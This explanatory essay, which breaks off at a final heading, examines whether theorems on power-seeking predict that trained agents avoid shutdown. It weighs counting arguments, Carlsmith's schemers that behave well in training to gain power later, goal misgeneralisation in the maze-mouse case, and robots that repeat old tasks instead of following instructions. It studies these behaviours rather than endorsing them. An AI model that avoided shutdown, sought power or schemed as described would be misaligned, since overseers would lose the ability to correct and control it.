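Gallow objects that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. Anything that helps an agent achieve its ends with no downside is useful by definition, including birthday candles. Tarsney replies that the results also show that agents will give something up or take some risk to gain power. For example, if one position extends an agent's options in every direction, the agent will risk a bad outcome to reach it, as long as the chance of that outcome is small enough.

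Tarsney applies these results to survival. A dead agent can bring about only one lottery over outcomes, and a living agent could bring about roughly the same one by doing nothing, so survival offers at least as many options as death. Tarsney admits that this involves some idealisation. The argument can fail when each step carries a penalty, because an agent that stays on and does nothing keeps losing a point per step and so cannot reproduce the result of being switched off.

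The requirement to treat all outcomes alike also helps explain the results for positive and negative rewards. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and stop at shutdown, a long future can be worth up to 10 at γ = 0.9, while shutdown is worth at most 1. When they lie between −1 and 0, a long future can be worth as little as −10, while shutdown is worth at least −1. The histories therefore don't have equal chances of being valuable, even though the individual rewards come from the same distribution. This makes random rewards for states different from random utilities for outcomes, and the shutdown prediction depends on which one training resembles.

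### Easy and hard to please

Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all possible positions by power can reliably predict what random agents prefer. A version of the proof with ten outcomes shows why. An agent can choose between two powers:

- It can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely.
- It can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each.

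An agent that is easy to please values nine of ten outcomes at 1 and the other at 0, while an agent that is hard to please values only one at 1 and the rest at 0.

| Agent | Value of ruling out an outcome | Value of promoting an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Most agents will prefer to rule out an outcome if the random draw nearly always produces agents that are easy to please, and to promote one if it nearly always produces agents that are hard to please. Both kinds of draw can treat all outcomes alike, so predicting which most agents will prefer requires some knowledge of their goals.

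For goal-conditioned agents, the wording of a request may supply some of this knowledge. Few outcomes satisfy an agent asked to reach a particular place if it values only reaching it, while many satisfy an agent asked to avoid a spill if it accepts any outcome without one. The same agent can therefore favour different kinds of power depending on the request.

Predictions become easier when an agent might gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better than this for any agent that maximises expected utility, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. But how much risk an agent would take to get it still depends on its goals. Suppose an agent's present position makes all ten outcomes equally likely, and a failed attempt to gain absolute power brings about the outcome it likes least. The hard-to-please agent expects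 a utility of 0.1 from its present position, so it gains from any attempt with more than a 10% chance of success. The easy-to-please agent already expects 0.9, so it needs a chance above 90%.

Thorstad objects that an agent can find power useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help with many of a person's goals, but most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. The objection is weaker for an agent that pursues only one target, because nothing else in its objective counts against seeking power. But if the task ends when the agent reaches its target, more power helps only by making success more likely or quicker.

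An agent can have even absolute power in Tarsney's sense without taking power from anyone else. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza together, each willing to accept whatever toppings another suggests. Each of them can bring about any order, so they all have absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not give way. Tarsney expects the results to have relatively little predictive value in a world where many agents limit one another's power and seeking more of it is risky.

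## Is a random draw a good model of what training produces?

The predictions about shutdown depend on the random-draw assumption. Krakovna and Kramar present it as a simplification, but Alexander Turner, whose theorems they use in their proof, thinks there is already experimental evidence against it.

### A mouse in a maze

Turner's main example, from a written exchange with Krakovna, is a neural network trained to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, and only reaching the cheese earned a reward. In other mazes, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

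This behaviour would be very unlikely if training picked a compatible objective at random. A compatible objective can match the training reward in every training maze and reward only the bottom-left square in all others. Very few compatible objectives would reliably lead the mouse to the cheese or the corner in new mazes. Before seeing the results, Turner predicted that the network would be drawn to things that had regularly accompanied reward, so it would tend to go to the corner and search for cheese more strongly once there.

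A made-up example shows how strong this evidence can be. Suppose each test maze has 100 open squares, 20 of them in the corner, and a random objective rewards one square in each maze. Under the random draw, the mouse then has a 20% chance of heading for the corner. Suppose the chance is 80% under Turner's hypothesis. If the mouse heads for the corner in all ten test mazes, that result is 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as probable under Turner's hypothesis as under the random draw. Someone who initially thought the random draw was a thousand times more likely than Turner's hypothesis should now think Turner's hypothesis is about a thousand times more likely. The ratio is this large only if the results in different mazes are independent. If a mouse that heads for the corner once always does so, ten mazes provide no more evidence than one, and the ratio is 4.

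Krakovna agreed that the training-compatible set does not predict how a network generalises, at least when the new situation is cut off from the training states. The paper made a narrower claim. In the hall with nine doors and a shutdown button, for example, an agent will probably not choose shutdown, even though we cannot say which of the ten final states it will choose.

Turner accepted that this follows from the assumption. But if the assumption gives a low probability to what networks actually do, it is less credible and lends less support to the shutdown prediction. Turner still considered power-seeking reasonably likely, but not because of this argument.

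Krakovna expected that an agent with the motivations Turner described would also seek some power, since power helps with many of the things that accompany reward. That is plausible, because a mouse that has been switched off can't reach the cheese or the corner. But the prediction would then follow from what the mouse has learned to seek, and counting compatible objectives would give no further support for it.

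Krakovna and Turner also disagreed about whether the argument applies to language models. Krakovna said that it assumes standard reinforcement learning and was not meant for them, although some version might hold for fine-tuned ones. Turner saw nothing in the theorem that excluded language models, but later granted one reason to exclude them, which is that fine-tuning can include a penalty for straying from the model's original behaviour and the theorem has no such penalty.

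### Does the agent need to contain a reward function?

Turner also doubted that the maze network was maximising an internal reward function. Krakovna and Kramar were open to this objection because they had described a learned goal as a set of internal representations of favoured and disfavoured outcomes.

A third participant replied that the proof doesn't need any such representation. A policy can be optimal for a reward function even if no part of the network computes that function, just as physical objects conserve momentum however people label them. The objective the policy pursues is likewise a description of its behaviour.

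This reply makes the proof work, but it doesn't show which objectives are likely. An objective that assigns 0 to every state makes every policy optimal, so knowing that an agent is optimal for *some* reward function doesn't help us predict what it will do. Turner made a similar point about the maze, that someone can nearly always find a reward function that explains the behaviour afterwards, and the test is whether an assumption predicts the behaviour in advance.

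Even after training, it may be hard to describe an agent's behaviour with a single reward vector. The researchers who studied the mouse suspected that its priorities changed with its position, so that it might set out for one thing and switch to another on the way. They also sketched a single objective that might explain the behaviour, in which the mouse gains more value the closer it is to the top right, gains a fixed extra amount on the cheese's square, discounts the future, and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the episode. They doubted that this would fit the data in detail. If no reward vector fits an agent well, the proof has no rewards to swap. For a goal-conditioned agent, this problem can arise separately for each request.

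### When training teaches nothing about new states

Thorstad's objection in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* applies to learning in general. If all compatible objectives are equally likely, training does not constrain what an agent does in states it has not visited. In the earlier example of the albino snake, an agent would then be as likely to favour stealing the snake as to favour walking away, whatever it had learned about other animals. Its chance of walking away would be at most one half, and would fall with every additional option, such as using the snake to scare children.

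Thorstad argues that modelling training as a random draw conflicts with what researchers know about current models, which learn to represent features such as theft and respond to them in new situations, though not perfectly. On this view, an agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests will probably honour an urgent and well-explained one in a new setting.

The objection is even stronger against unrestricted mappings. In the hall, an agent that had learned 10,000 words perfectly would still have only a 10% chance of following a new one, and a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of following 20 new words in a row. Any agent that regularly follows held-out requests is therefore strong evidence against this version of the random draw.

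Mappings with shared structure fit such agents better, but the features that let values carry over to new states also rule out many of the swaps that the shutdown prediction depends on.

Thorstad's objection does not show that agents will comply with shutdown requests. An agent that has never encountered shutdown has not learned how to respond to it, and may have learned to value only things it can get while switched on. Thorstad accepts a related concern, that current training may expose agents to too few shutdown requests, but points out that the theorem does not establish it.

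### Would rough symmetry be enough?

Equal probability is more than the proof needs, since it only compares each objective that favours shutdown with its n swapped partners. Suppose that each partner is at least 1/r times as likely as the original. The objectives that favour staying on are then, in total, at least n/r times as likely as those that favour shutdown, so

P(avoids shutdown) ≥ n / (n + r).

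Equal probability guarantees r = 1. Larger values of r allow for training that favours shutdown over the alternatives:

| r | Nine usable states | 99 usable states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 3 | 75% | 97% |
| 9 | 50% | 92% |
| 99 | 8% | 50% |

Turner's example does not refute this version. Training might make cheese-seeking objectives a million times as likely as others and still leave r at 1, as long as it does not favour shutdown over the other options in the new situation. The mouse's behaviour shows that the draw is far from uniform, but does not show whether it favours shutdown.

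Thorstad's objection affects r. If an agent has learned to accept shutdown requests, objectives that value shutdown highly may be far more likely than their swapped partners. If it has learned to value apples and the new rooms contain apples, the bias goes the other way, and the probability of staying on exceeds the figures for r = 1. So rough symmetry is most plausible when neither shutdown nor its alternatives resemble anything from training.

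Whether symmetry is plausible for a goal mapping also depends on the request. It is plausible for "green" but not for "shut down", because an agent that has learned anything about what "shut down" means will treat the shutdown state differently when given that request.

If agents tend to value a state similarly under every request, swapping two states under "green" alone may produce a mapping that training almost never would. The swap should then apply under all requests, and r should compare the resulting mapping with the original.

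Tarsney notes that results that depend on substantial assumptions about an agent's final goals can give only limited support to a general claim about power. Rough symmetry is a weaker assumption than equal probability, but it is still a claim about what training does, and the theorem gives no evidence for it.

### Preferences that follow from training history

Brown and Young provide detailed evidence about which compatible goals agents learn. Their mazes contained objects in three colours and four shapes, giving 12 possible training goals. They trained 12 agents to reach one object each, and another 96 to reach two objects in sequence. They tested each of the 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes the agents had never encountered, for 100 episodes per pair. They later trained 190 more agents in mazes that also contained distracting objects.

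Across this larger collection of agents, the object scores mentioned earlier predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the pairs not used to fit them, excluding near-ties.

This result is compatible with a random draw that gives each object a fixed value, because an agent's choices between some pairs of objects would still predict its choices between others. It counts against a draw that assigns new rewards independently in every maze, because predictions would then be right only half the time.

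The pattern of the preferences is stronger evidence. Shape usually affected the agents' preferences more than colour did, and crosses had the most influence. Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. One trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the second goal's new feature. For example, training on a red cross after a red diamond mainly strengthened the agent's preference for red, and it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

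Brown and Young tried to predict these preferences from the training history. Their model assigns each feature a value, simulates how training changes these values, and adds them up for each object. A single set of 57 fitted parameters covers all 298 agents. The model correctly predicted the preferred object in 79% of clear cases, excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object, and in 88% including them. When Brown and Young fitted the parameters only to agents trained in one stage, the model's prediction error for agents trained in two stages was about half that of a uniform guess.

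These patterns would be surprising if the values of new objects were random and unrelated to training. They also show that the training-compatible set leaves out useful information, because it depends on what an agent did in training but not on the order in which it learned. Two goal-conditioned agents might respond perfectly to the same words and still differ on a new one because they learned those words in different orders.

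The experiments used one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and each training history had a single random seed. No agent received a goal input or could shut down, so the results do not measure r.

### How the training method changes the goal

The training method can determine which goal an agent learns, even when the tasks stay the same. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* compares training on a fixed mix of levels with training on levels that an adversary selects for high *regret*, the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own.

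Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and only 2% of training levels distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, such as reaching the cheese's usual location. An agent that pursues the proxy then has an average return at most 0.02 below the best possible. If training stops once the agent is within 0.05 of the best average return, it could produce this agent. But if an adversary chose only levels that distinguish the two goals, the agent could lose as much as 1 and fail the same 0.05 standard.

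In the paper's experiments, ordinary training produced agents that pursued the proxy goal unless enough levels distinguished it from the intended goal. This took about 10% of levels in a maze where the cheese was usually in one corner and in a task with keys and chests, but only about 1% in a maze where the cheese was usually on a dish. In the corner maze, every regret-based method learned the intended goal when 1% of levels distinguished it from the proxy.

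The strongest adversary could modify existing levels and knew the best achievable return for each. It prevented the failure in all three tasks at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%. When the same method had to estimate the best return from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests task. Adversaries that could create new distinguishing levels prevented the failure even when the original mix had none.

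These results show another weakness in the definition of the training-compatible set. If even one training level distinguishes the cheese from the corner, an agent that always goes to the corner is not optimal in training, so "go to the corner" is not in the set. But ordinary training produced such agents. So the set can exclude the objective that agents learn, in addition to including many that they are very unlikely to learn.

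Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, explain why an agent might settle on a suboptimal policy for a time. Their theory concerns an idealised learner that, leaving out smaller terms, favours policies with a low value of

nG + λ ln n.

Here n is the number of recorded episodes, G is the policy's regret, and λ measures its complexity. Suppose a simple policy has a regret of 0.1 and a complexity of 2, while a complex policy has zero regret and a complexity of 10. The learner favors the simple policy for about the first 500 episodes and the complex one after that.

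Elliott and colleagues found similar stages in a real network. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere in the grid in the others. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. It then learned to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if possible, and finally to go directly to the cheese. At each transition, regret fell sharply while estimated complexity rose. If training had ended at the middle stage, the agent would have pursued something close to the proxy, even though most episodes gave it evidence against doing so.

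### Counting functions and counting networks

The shutdown theorem is one of several *counting arguments* in AI safety, which infer that training will probably produce a certain type of system because there are more possible systems of that type. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses a well-known one about "schemers", models that behave well in training to gain power later. Schemers could earn high reward with a wide range of long-term goals, while non-schemers need fairly specific goals, so there seem to be more possible schemers.

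Belrose and Pope (2024) attack this reasoning with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They consider a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Since there are 19,999 possible sums, a function chosen at random from those that fit the examples has a 1 in 19,999 chance of solving any given new problem. The counting argument therefore implies that the network will almost never add correctly outside its examples, but such networks do generalise.

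Researchers can also deliberately train networks that fail to generalise. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out data. These networks were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%. An ordinary training run scored 98.5%, although many of the bad networks had similar parameters.

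Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour one. They also deny that goals are the right thing to count. On their view, a network learns patterns of behaviour, and observers describe some of these as pursuing a goal. They doubt that training will normally produce a "goal slot" whose contents can change while the rest of the system stays the same.

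A goal-conditioned agent has an input for its goal, but the operator controls only what goes into that input. Training shapes the mapping from the input to behaviour along with everything else the network learns, so having a goal input is no reason to treat all mappings as equally likely.

In comments on the essay, Evan Hubinger and Steven Byrnes defended a different kind of counting. They argued that simple behaviours can be produced in more ways because they leave more of a network's or program's details free. Suppose ten bits specify a program. A behaviour that depends on only three of them occurs in 2⁷ = 128 programs, while one that depends on eight occurs in 2² = 4. Counting programs therefore favours simple behaviours, and doesn't predict that networks will fail to generalise. Byrnes concluded that counting arguments and simplicity arguments are two ways of looking at the same thing.

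Another commenter asked what counting goals adds once each goal is weighted by its simplicity. They pointed to CoinRun, where varying the coin's position in 2% of training levels was enough to teach most agents to seek the coin. A vast number of strange goals would also have fit those levels, but they appear to be more complicated. A defender of counting replied that unwanted goals could still outweigh the intended one even after this weighting. Whether they do depends on the weights, which neither side estimated for shutdown.

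### Evidence that networks favour simple functions

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) measured how strongly networks favour simple functions before training. The researchers gave small networks random parameters 100 million times and recorded which of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions of seven yes-or-no inputs each network computed. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its complexity in bits. This offset the number of functions with complexity K, which grows roughly as 2ᴷ.

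An idealised calculation shows how much a draw weighted towards simpler functions can differ from a uniform one. Suppose complexity runs from 1 to 128 bits, with 2ᴷ functions at level K. If all functions are equally likely, only about 0.1% of draws have a complexity of 118 bits or less. If each function is instead weighted by 2⁻ᴷ, all 128 levels are equally likely, and the share rises to 92%.

The bias depends on how the network is set up. Drawing the parameters from a much wider distribution weakened the preference for simple functions, and training could not make up for it. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) explains that a simplicity bias helps when simple functions describe the data, but will probably hurt when the data are closer to random. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) adds that almost any learning preference could be described as a preference for simplicity, so the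 label alone does not explain why a network generalises well.

The probability of an outcome depends on how we define "random". *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random inside the circle. Similarly, in the hall with nine doors, the chance of avoiding shutdown is 90% if we draw from the ten final states but 50% if we draw from "on" and "off".

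One commenter on that essay replied that friendly goals would make up a tiny fraction of almost any reasonable space of possibilities. The essay's author answered by analogy that only a tiny fraction of the possible genomes for animals at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, but a selection process can still make legs common. The number of possibilities therefore matters less than what the process selects.

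### What does simplicity imply for shutdown?

Suppose the weight of an objective halves with every extra bit needed to describe it. The agent can shut down or choose one of nine alternatives, and each objective favours exactly one of these ten options. If each alternative takes b more bits to describe than shutdown, the probability of avoiding shutdown is 9/(9 + 2ᵇ):

| Extra bits for each alternative | Avoids shutdown |
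|---|---|
| −2 | 97% |
| 0 | 90% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.9% |

This is the earlier formula with r = 2ᵇ. A ten-bit difference in description length would cancel the effect of about a thousand alternatives, so small differences in length can matter more than the number of alternatives.

The number of rooms might not affect how often the agent avoids shutdown. Singling out one of n similar rooms takes about log₂ n bits, which divides the weight of each room's objective by n, so the n objectives together have the same weight as one that needs no such label. If shutdown has a distinctive feature, such as a red button, and its objective is otherwise as simple, the agent avoids shutdown only half the time, however many rooms there are. If shutdown is just another door in the row, its objective needs a label too, and the agent again avoids shutdown 90% of the time when there are nine rooms.

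The simplest objectives have different implications for shutdown. In training episodes of fixed length, an objective that gives the same reward in every state is consistent with any behaviour. If shutdown gives its reward only once, a positive constant makes the agent stay on, a negative constant makes it shut down, and zero leaves it indifferent.

Tasks that end on success can favour shutdown more directly. If an episode ends when a robot fetches the requested object, the objective "every step gives a reward of −1" can fit a perfect training record. The same objective can make the robot press a new shutdown button instead of fetching a distant object. It is simpler than an objective that rewards fetching the requested object, and it can be the same for every request, because the robot needs the request only to find out which object ends the episode.

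However, networks produce actions, so their bias need not favour the objectives that are shortest to describe. "Win at chess" is a short objective, but a policy that achieves it is complicated. The room robot described earlier drove straight up in every training episode, so "always go up" is probably simpler than any policy that looks for a tile. A robot that always goes up would shut itself down if the shutdown button were above it, but would ignore a button to its left.

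Belrose and Pope argue that current evidence about network biases points away from scheming. One reason is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. The same bias would make an agent respond to a new shutdown button much as it responded to similar things in training, which could mean pressing it, avoiding it or driving past.

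Elliott and colleagues suggest that acquiring resources or control may be simpler to represent than many policies tailored to different situations. This matters especially for goal-conditioned agents, because the single rule "first gain resources, then pursue the request" could serve many requests. But "shut down when asked, whatever the request" is also a single rule. A simplicity bias could extend either rule to new requests, depending on which one had earned reward in training.

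## What do trained agents do with goals they were never trained on?

If training picks an unrestricted goal mapping at random, an agent will pursue a held-out goal only by chance. Experiments with robots and video games bear on this prediction, but a success rate alone is not enough to test it, because an agent can fail for different reasons. Suppose someone asks a robot for the cup on a table that also holds a can. The robot can

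- fetch the cup
- fetch the can, with no sign of difficulty
- drop the cup, or wave its arm about without reaching anything.

Fetching the can shows that the request led the robot to the wrong objective, but dropping the cup doesn't, because the robot may have had the right objective and too little skill.

If a scene offers five equally accessible tasks and a random objective favours one of them, the agent should do each task 20% of the time, including the requested task and any task it practised in that scene. An agent that nearly always repeats its old task is therefore as much evidence against a random draw as an agent that nearly always obeys.

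### Targets on the other side of the table

In 2023, Yang and colleagues compared methods for training goal-conditioned agents from recorded attempts, without further practice. Most of their tasks used a simulated robot arm, and the goal input was a target position. In one group of tasks, the arm had to push a box, and in all the recordings both the box and its target were on the right side of the tabletop. They then moved the starting position, the target or both to the left. The table gives success rates for plain imitation and for the best version of their own method, GOAT, which gives more weight to recorded actions that worked well.

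| Box starts | Target | GOAT | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right (as in training) | 96.2% | 78.9% |
| Left | Right | 78.8% | 33.5% |
| Right | Left | 75.6% | 25.6% |
| Left | Left | 75.6% | 20.9% |

GOAT succeeded 91.2% of the time on the nine trained tasks and 70.9% of the time across all 17 tasks that differed from training. Plain imitation's success rate fell from 59.5% to 21.7%. Each figure is an average over five trained agents, with 200 random goals per task.

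The paper does not give a chance level, but we can make a rough estimate. If a random objective sent the box to a random point in a square 30 centimetres wide, and anything within 5 centimetres of the target counted as success, the success rate would be at most π × 5²/30², or about 9%. GOAT did far better than that on the left side of the table, where it had never been given a target in training.

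The failures are harder to interpret because a low success rate could reflect either a wrong objective or poor skill. When the arm had to slide an object to a target, GOAT's success rate fell from 77% for near targets to 25% for far ones. A far target requires a harder push, so the arm may have aimed correctly but misjudged the force.

Yang and colleagues' simpler task, steering a point across a plane, is more informative because they plotted the paths. An agent trained by plain imitation on clean expert recordings, mainly from the upper half of the circle, also reached targets on the lower half. An agent trained on the same recordings with a more cautious method, which assigns low values to unfamiliar actions, kept the point in the upper half even when the target was on the lower half.

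### How the form of the goal input matters

When goals are given as coordinates, an agent can easily apply what it learned from some goals to others. In a plane, the best move is always towards the target, so a network that learns to subtract its own position from the target's can handle targets anywhere. A network won't necessarily learn this, though. *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an experiment in which all training targets lay in one quarter of the workspace and test targets could lie anywhere. Performance fell, but a network with built-in rotational symmetry did better than one without it. An agent that mastered only the trained quarter would still have succeeded on about 25% of the test targets.

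Other inputs provide no such link. *Versatile and Generalizable Manipulation via Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Grounded Object Detection* (2025) compares ways of telling a robot which of eight objects to reach, five of which appear in training. One method uses a list of eight numbers, with a 1 for the requested object and 0 for the others. The numbers for the three unseen objects are 0 throughout training, so the reward signal never adjusts the connections from those inputs. When one of these numbers first becomes 1, its effect depends partly on connections that still have their random starting values, which is about as close as a real network comes to the unrestricted mapping.

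Another method in the same comparison marks the requested object's position in white on a black image. A new object produces much the same kind of input as an old one, so a robot that has learned to reach for the white area doesn't need to learn a new rule.

More recent methods build such links deliberately. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) describes a goal by how long it takes to reach from other states, and reports better performance across 20 locomotion and manipulation tasks. The method in *Bilinear Flow Policy* (2026) learns from demonstrations how actions vary with the observation and the goal, and extends these relations to new goals. It greatly improved success on unseen goals in five simulated tasks and two real-robot tasks, but needs compact goal inputs and does not yet handle goals given as images or language.

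Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) address tasks that combine familiar pieces in new ways in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*. They used a predictive model to generate outcomes that no single recording contained, and trained the agent on those outcomes as goals. This significantly improved generalisation, partly by enlarging the set of goals the agent trains on.

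### Typed instructions in unfamiliar games

Language links trained goals to even more untrained ones, since a new instruction usually consists of familiar words. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent, built on Google's Gemini model, that follows typed instructions in three-dimensional video games using a keyboard and mouse. The researchers tested it in ASKA and Minecraft, two games they had excluded from its gameplay training. In Minecraft it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, such as harvesting coal or fighting zombies. Its predecessor, SIMA 1, completed only two types of task.

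An agent that completed a task in a category may not succeed reliably in that category. But the tasks were hard. People who had never played these games succeeded on roughly 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample from ASKA. They often ran out of time, while the agents more often failed because they explored poorly. If an agent fails to find coal because it explored poorly, that does not show it was pursuing a different goal.

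An agent with a random objective would be very unlikely to produce coal on request in a world with so many other things to do. But the agent already had general knowledge from Gemini's pretraining, so the game was new to it in a narrower sense than "green" was new to the room robot. Pretraining could supply the meaning of an instruction, but the agent still needed gameplay training to act on it. In the ten training environments, the Gemini models without gameplay training succeeded on only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks.

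### Robots that repeat the old task

The vision-language-action models that control robot arms can fail in the opposite way. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks in four groups. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the standard test repeats the training tasks with only tiny shifts in the objects' starting positions. A model can therefore score above 90% by recalling what it did in training.

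Zhou and colleagues gave a robot arm strings such as "xxx" in place of an instruction to put salad dressing in a basket. The arm still fetched the salad dressing. When they removed the bottle, the arm went to the bottle's usual place and closed on nothing.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that leaving the instruction blank made almost no difference to OpenVLA-OFT's performance on one group of tasks. They then changed the instructions to name a different object in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero across the models, and in nearly all the cases they examined, the robot arm carried out its original task. In one, it picked up the alphabet soup when the instruction named butter.

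Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning had reduced performance much less. A model that ignores its instructions will also pass a rewording test, so this result doesn't show that the model has a good grasp of language.

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 new instructions for familiar LIBERO scenes and recorded how often each model completed the requested task and how often it completed the task it had learned in that scene. The last column is 100% minus both figures. It gives the minimum share of episodes in which the model completed neither task, since it may have completed both in some episodes.

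| Model | Requested task | Old task | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% | At least 21.0% |
| π₀ | 9.6% | 45.0% | At least 45.4% |
| π₀.₅ | 13.2% | 60.9% | At least 25.9% |

Some of the "neither" episodes came from poor skill. π₀.₅ touched the requested object in 30.8% of episodes but completed the requested task in only 13.2%.

Poor skill does not explain the results in the old-task column. In one group of 15 tasks, Fang and colleagues removed the object that the arm had learned to fetch and repeated the instructions. π₀.₅'s success on the requested tasks rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, so the arm had evidently been capable of many of the tasks it had failed before.

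It is less clear whether a robot that repeats an old task is pursuing an objective, because it could be replaying a memorised movement. Zhou and colleagues found evidence of replay when they moved an object more than a short distance. The success rates of OpenVLA and π₀ fell to zero, and the arm went to the object's old location.

Fang and colleagues' experiments with a physical robot suggest something more like pursuit, at least for π₀.₅, because they moved the objects between trials. In one scene, they fine-tuned the model on a cup, then asked it for a cube or a basketball. It succeeded in five of ten trials with the cube and six of ten with the basketball. In four of the five failures with the cube, the robot followed habits from training instead of the instruction. A robot that picked one of the three objects at random and never fumbled would have about a 4% chance of succeeding in at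 least 11 of the 20 trials. This is some evidence that the instruction mattered, even though the robot often went for something else.

### Why ignoring the request fits the training

Like the room robot, a robot that is given only one instruction in each scene can pass its training while ignoring the instruction. For example, the robot might pursue the same objective under both "soup" and "butter", one that favours soup in one scene and butter in the other. If the operator then types "butter" in the soup scene, the robot fetches soup.

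This stops working when one scene has several tasks, because no single objective can strictly favour both soup and butter from the same starting state. One of LIBERO's task groups has ten tasks in a single scene. When Fang and colleagues removed the instructions from that group, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 10.0% of the time and π₀.₅ 10.2%, about what we would expect from a robot that always does the same one of the ten tasks. In a group where the scene alone identifies the task, they still succeeded 98.2% and 56.6% of the time without instructions.

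With instructions, π₀.₅ reached 98.0% in the ten-task scene. So it learned to follow instructions where the training data required it to, but it could still repeat its old task in other scenes.

Even a few demonstrations of other tasks may not be enough to overcome a strong habit. Fang and colleagues express the problem with Bayes' rule:

P(a | o, l) ∝ P(a | o) · P(l | a, o)

Here a is an action, o is what the robot sees and l is the instruction. The first factor on the right is how likely the action is given the scene alone, and the second is how well the instruction fits the action. For the physical robot, the researchers typically recorded 20 demonstrations of one task and one of each alternative. If the first factor follows those frequencies, the common task is 20 times as likely as each alternative given the scene alone. The instruction must then fit an alternative more than 20 times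 as well as it fits the common task to change the outcome.

### Breaking the link between scene and task

The most direct remedy is to show the robot different tasks in the same scene. Fang and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations for four of the less common tasks and ran ten trials of each. With no demonstrations, π₀.₅ succeeded in 3 of the 40 trials. One demonstration per task raised this to 8, and two raised it to 22. A robot that guessed among the three tasks in each scene and carried out every guess perfectly would succeed about 13 times.

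They also tried strengthening the instruction's influence without changing π₀.₅ itself. They computed one set of movements with the instruction and another from a separate model that used only the scene, then exaggerated the difference:

a = a_scene + ω(a_instruction − a_scene)

With ω = 1, π₀.₅ moves as it normally would, and a larger ω gives the instruction more influence. At ω = 1.5, success on the 50 new instructions rose from 13.2% to 21.7%, and the share of episodes in which π₀.₅ completed the old task fell from 60.9% to 36.2%. But most of the drop in old-task completions became failures at both tasks, whose share rose from at least 25.9% to at least 42.1%.

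Randomly blanking out instructions during training had the opposite effect. Fang and colleagues did this while fine-tuning π₀.₅ so that one network could produce both sets of movements. A training example without an instruction can teach a robot only what to do in that scene. On the 15 tasks mentioned earlier, success on the requested task fell from 24.4% to 3.7%, and the share of episodes that completed the old task rose from 56.9% to 86.5%.

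More varied training seems to help. *π0.7* (2026) describes a later model in the same family, trained on many robots, homes and tasks, including failed attempts labelled by quality. The researchers asked it to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although their data contained only the opposite task, and, in another test, to put rubbish in the bin for dirty dishes and dishes in the rubbish bin. It did significantly better than earlier models on both. These reversed tasks are particularly useful because, as the paper acknowledges, the training data are so broad that it is generally hard to say how new an instruction is.

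A model can also avoid the shortcut without such broad robot data. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with a general model that reasons in text before each movement. They trained it on LIBERO by rewarding success, without demonstrations. It succeeded in 57.4% of episodes on LIBERO-PRO's new tasks in familiar scenes, compared with 74.4% on the original tasks. π₀.₅ succeeded in 0.75% of episodes on the new tasks and 96.9% on the original ones.

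Both models trained on the same 40 tasks. In scenes with only one task, ignoring the request was compatible with either model's training, but only π₀.₅ usually ignored it. Tang and colleagues suggest the difference may come from reasoning about a task instead of imitating demonstrations. Their comparison can't isolate the cause, because the models also differ in size and earlier training.

Their base model shows that a low success rate can be misleading evidence about goals. Before the robot training, it succeeded on 1.6% of LIBERO tasks. After training on three of the four groups, it succeeded on 39.0% of the tasks in the fourth, up from 0.4%. Tang and colleagues think that the base model could already read an instruction and a scene, and that training taught it to act on them. The fully trained model failed in 42.6% of episodes on new tasks, and their results don't separate these failures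 by cause. But it also failed in 25.6% of episodes on the original tasks, so lack of skill could account for more than half of the failures on new tasks.

### Which mappings remain

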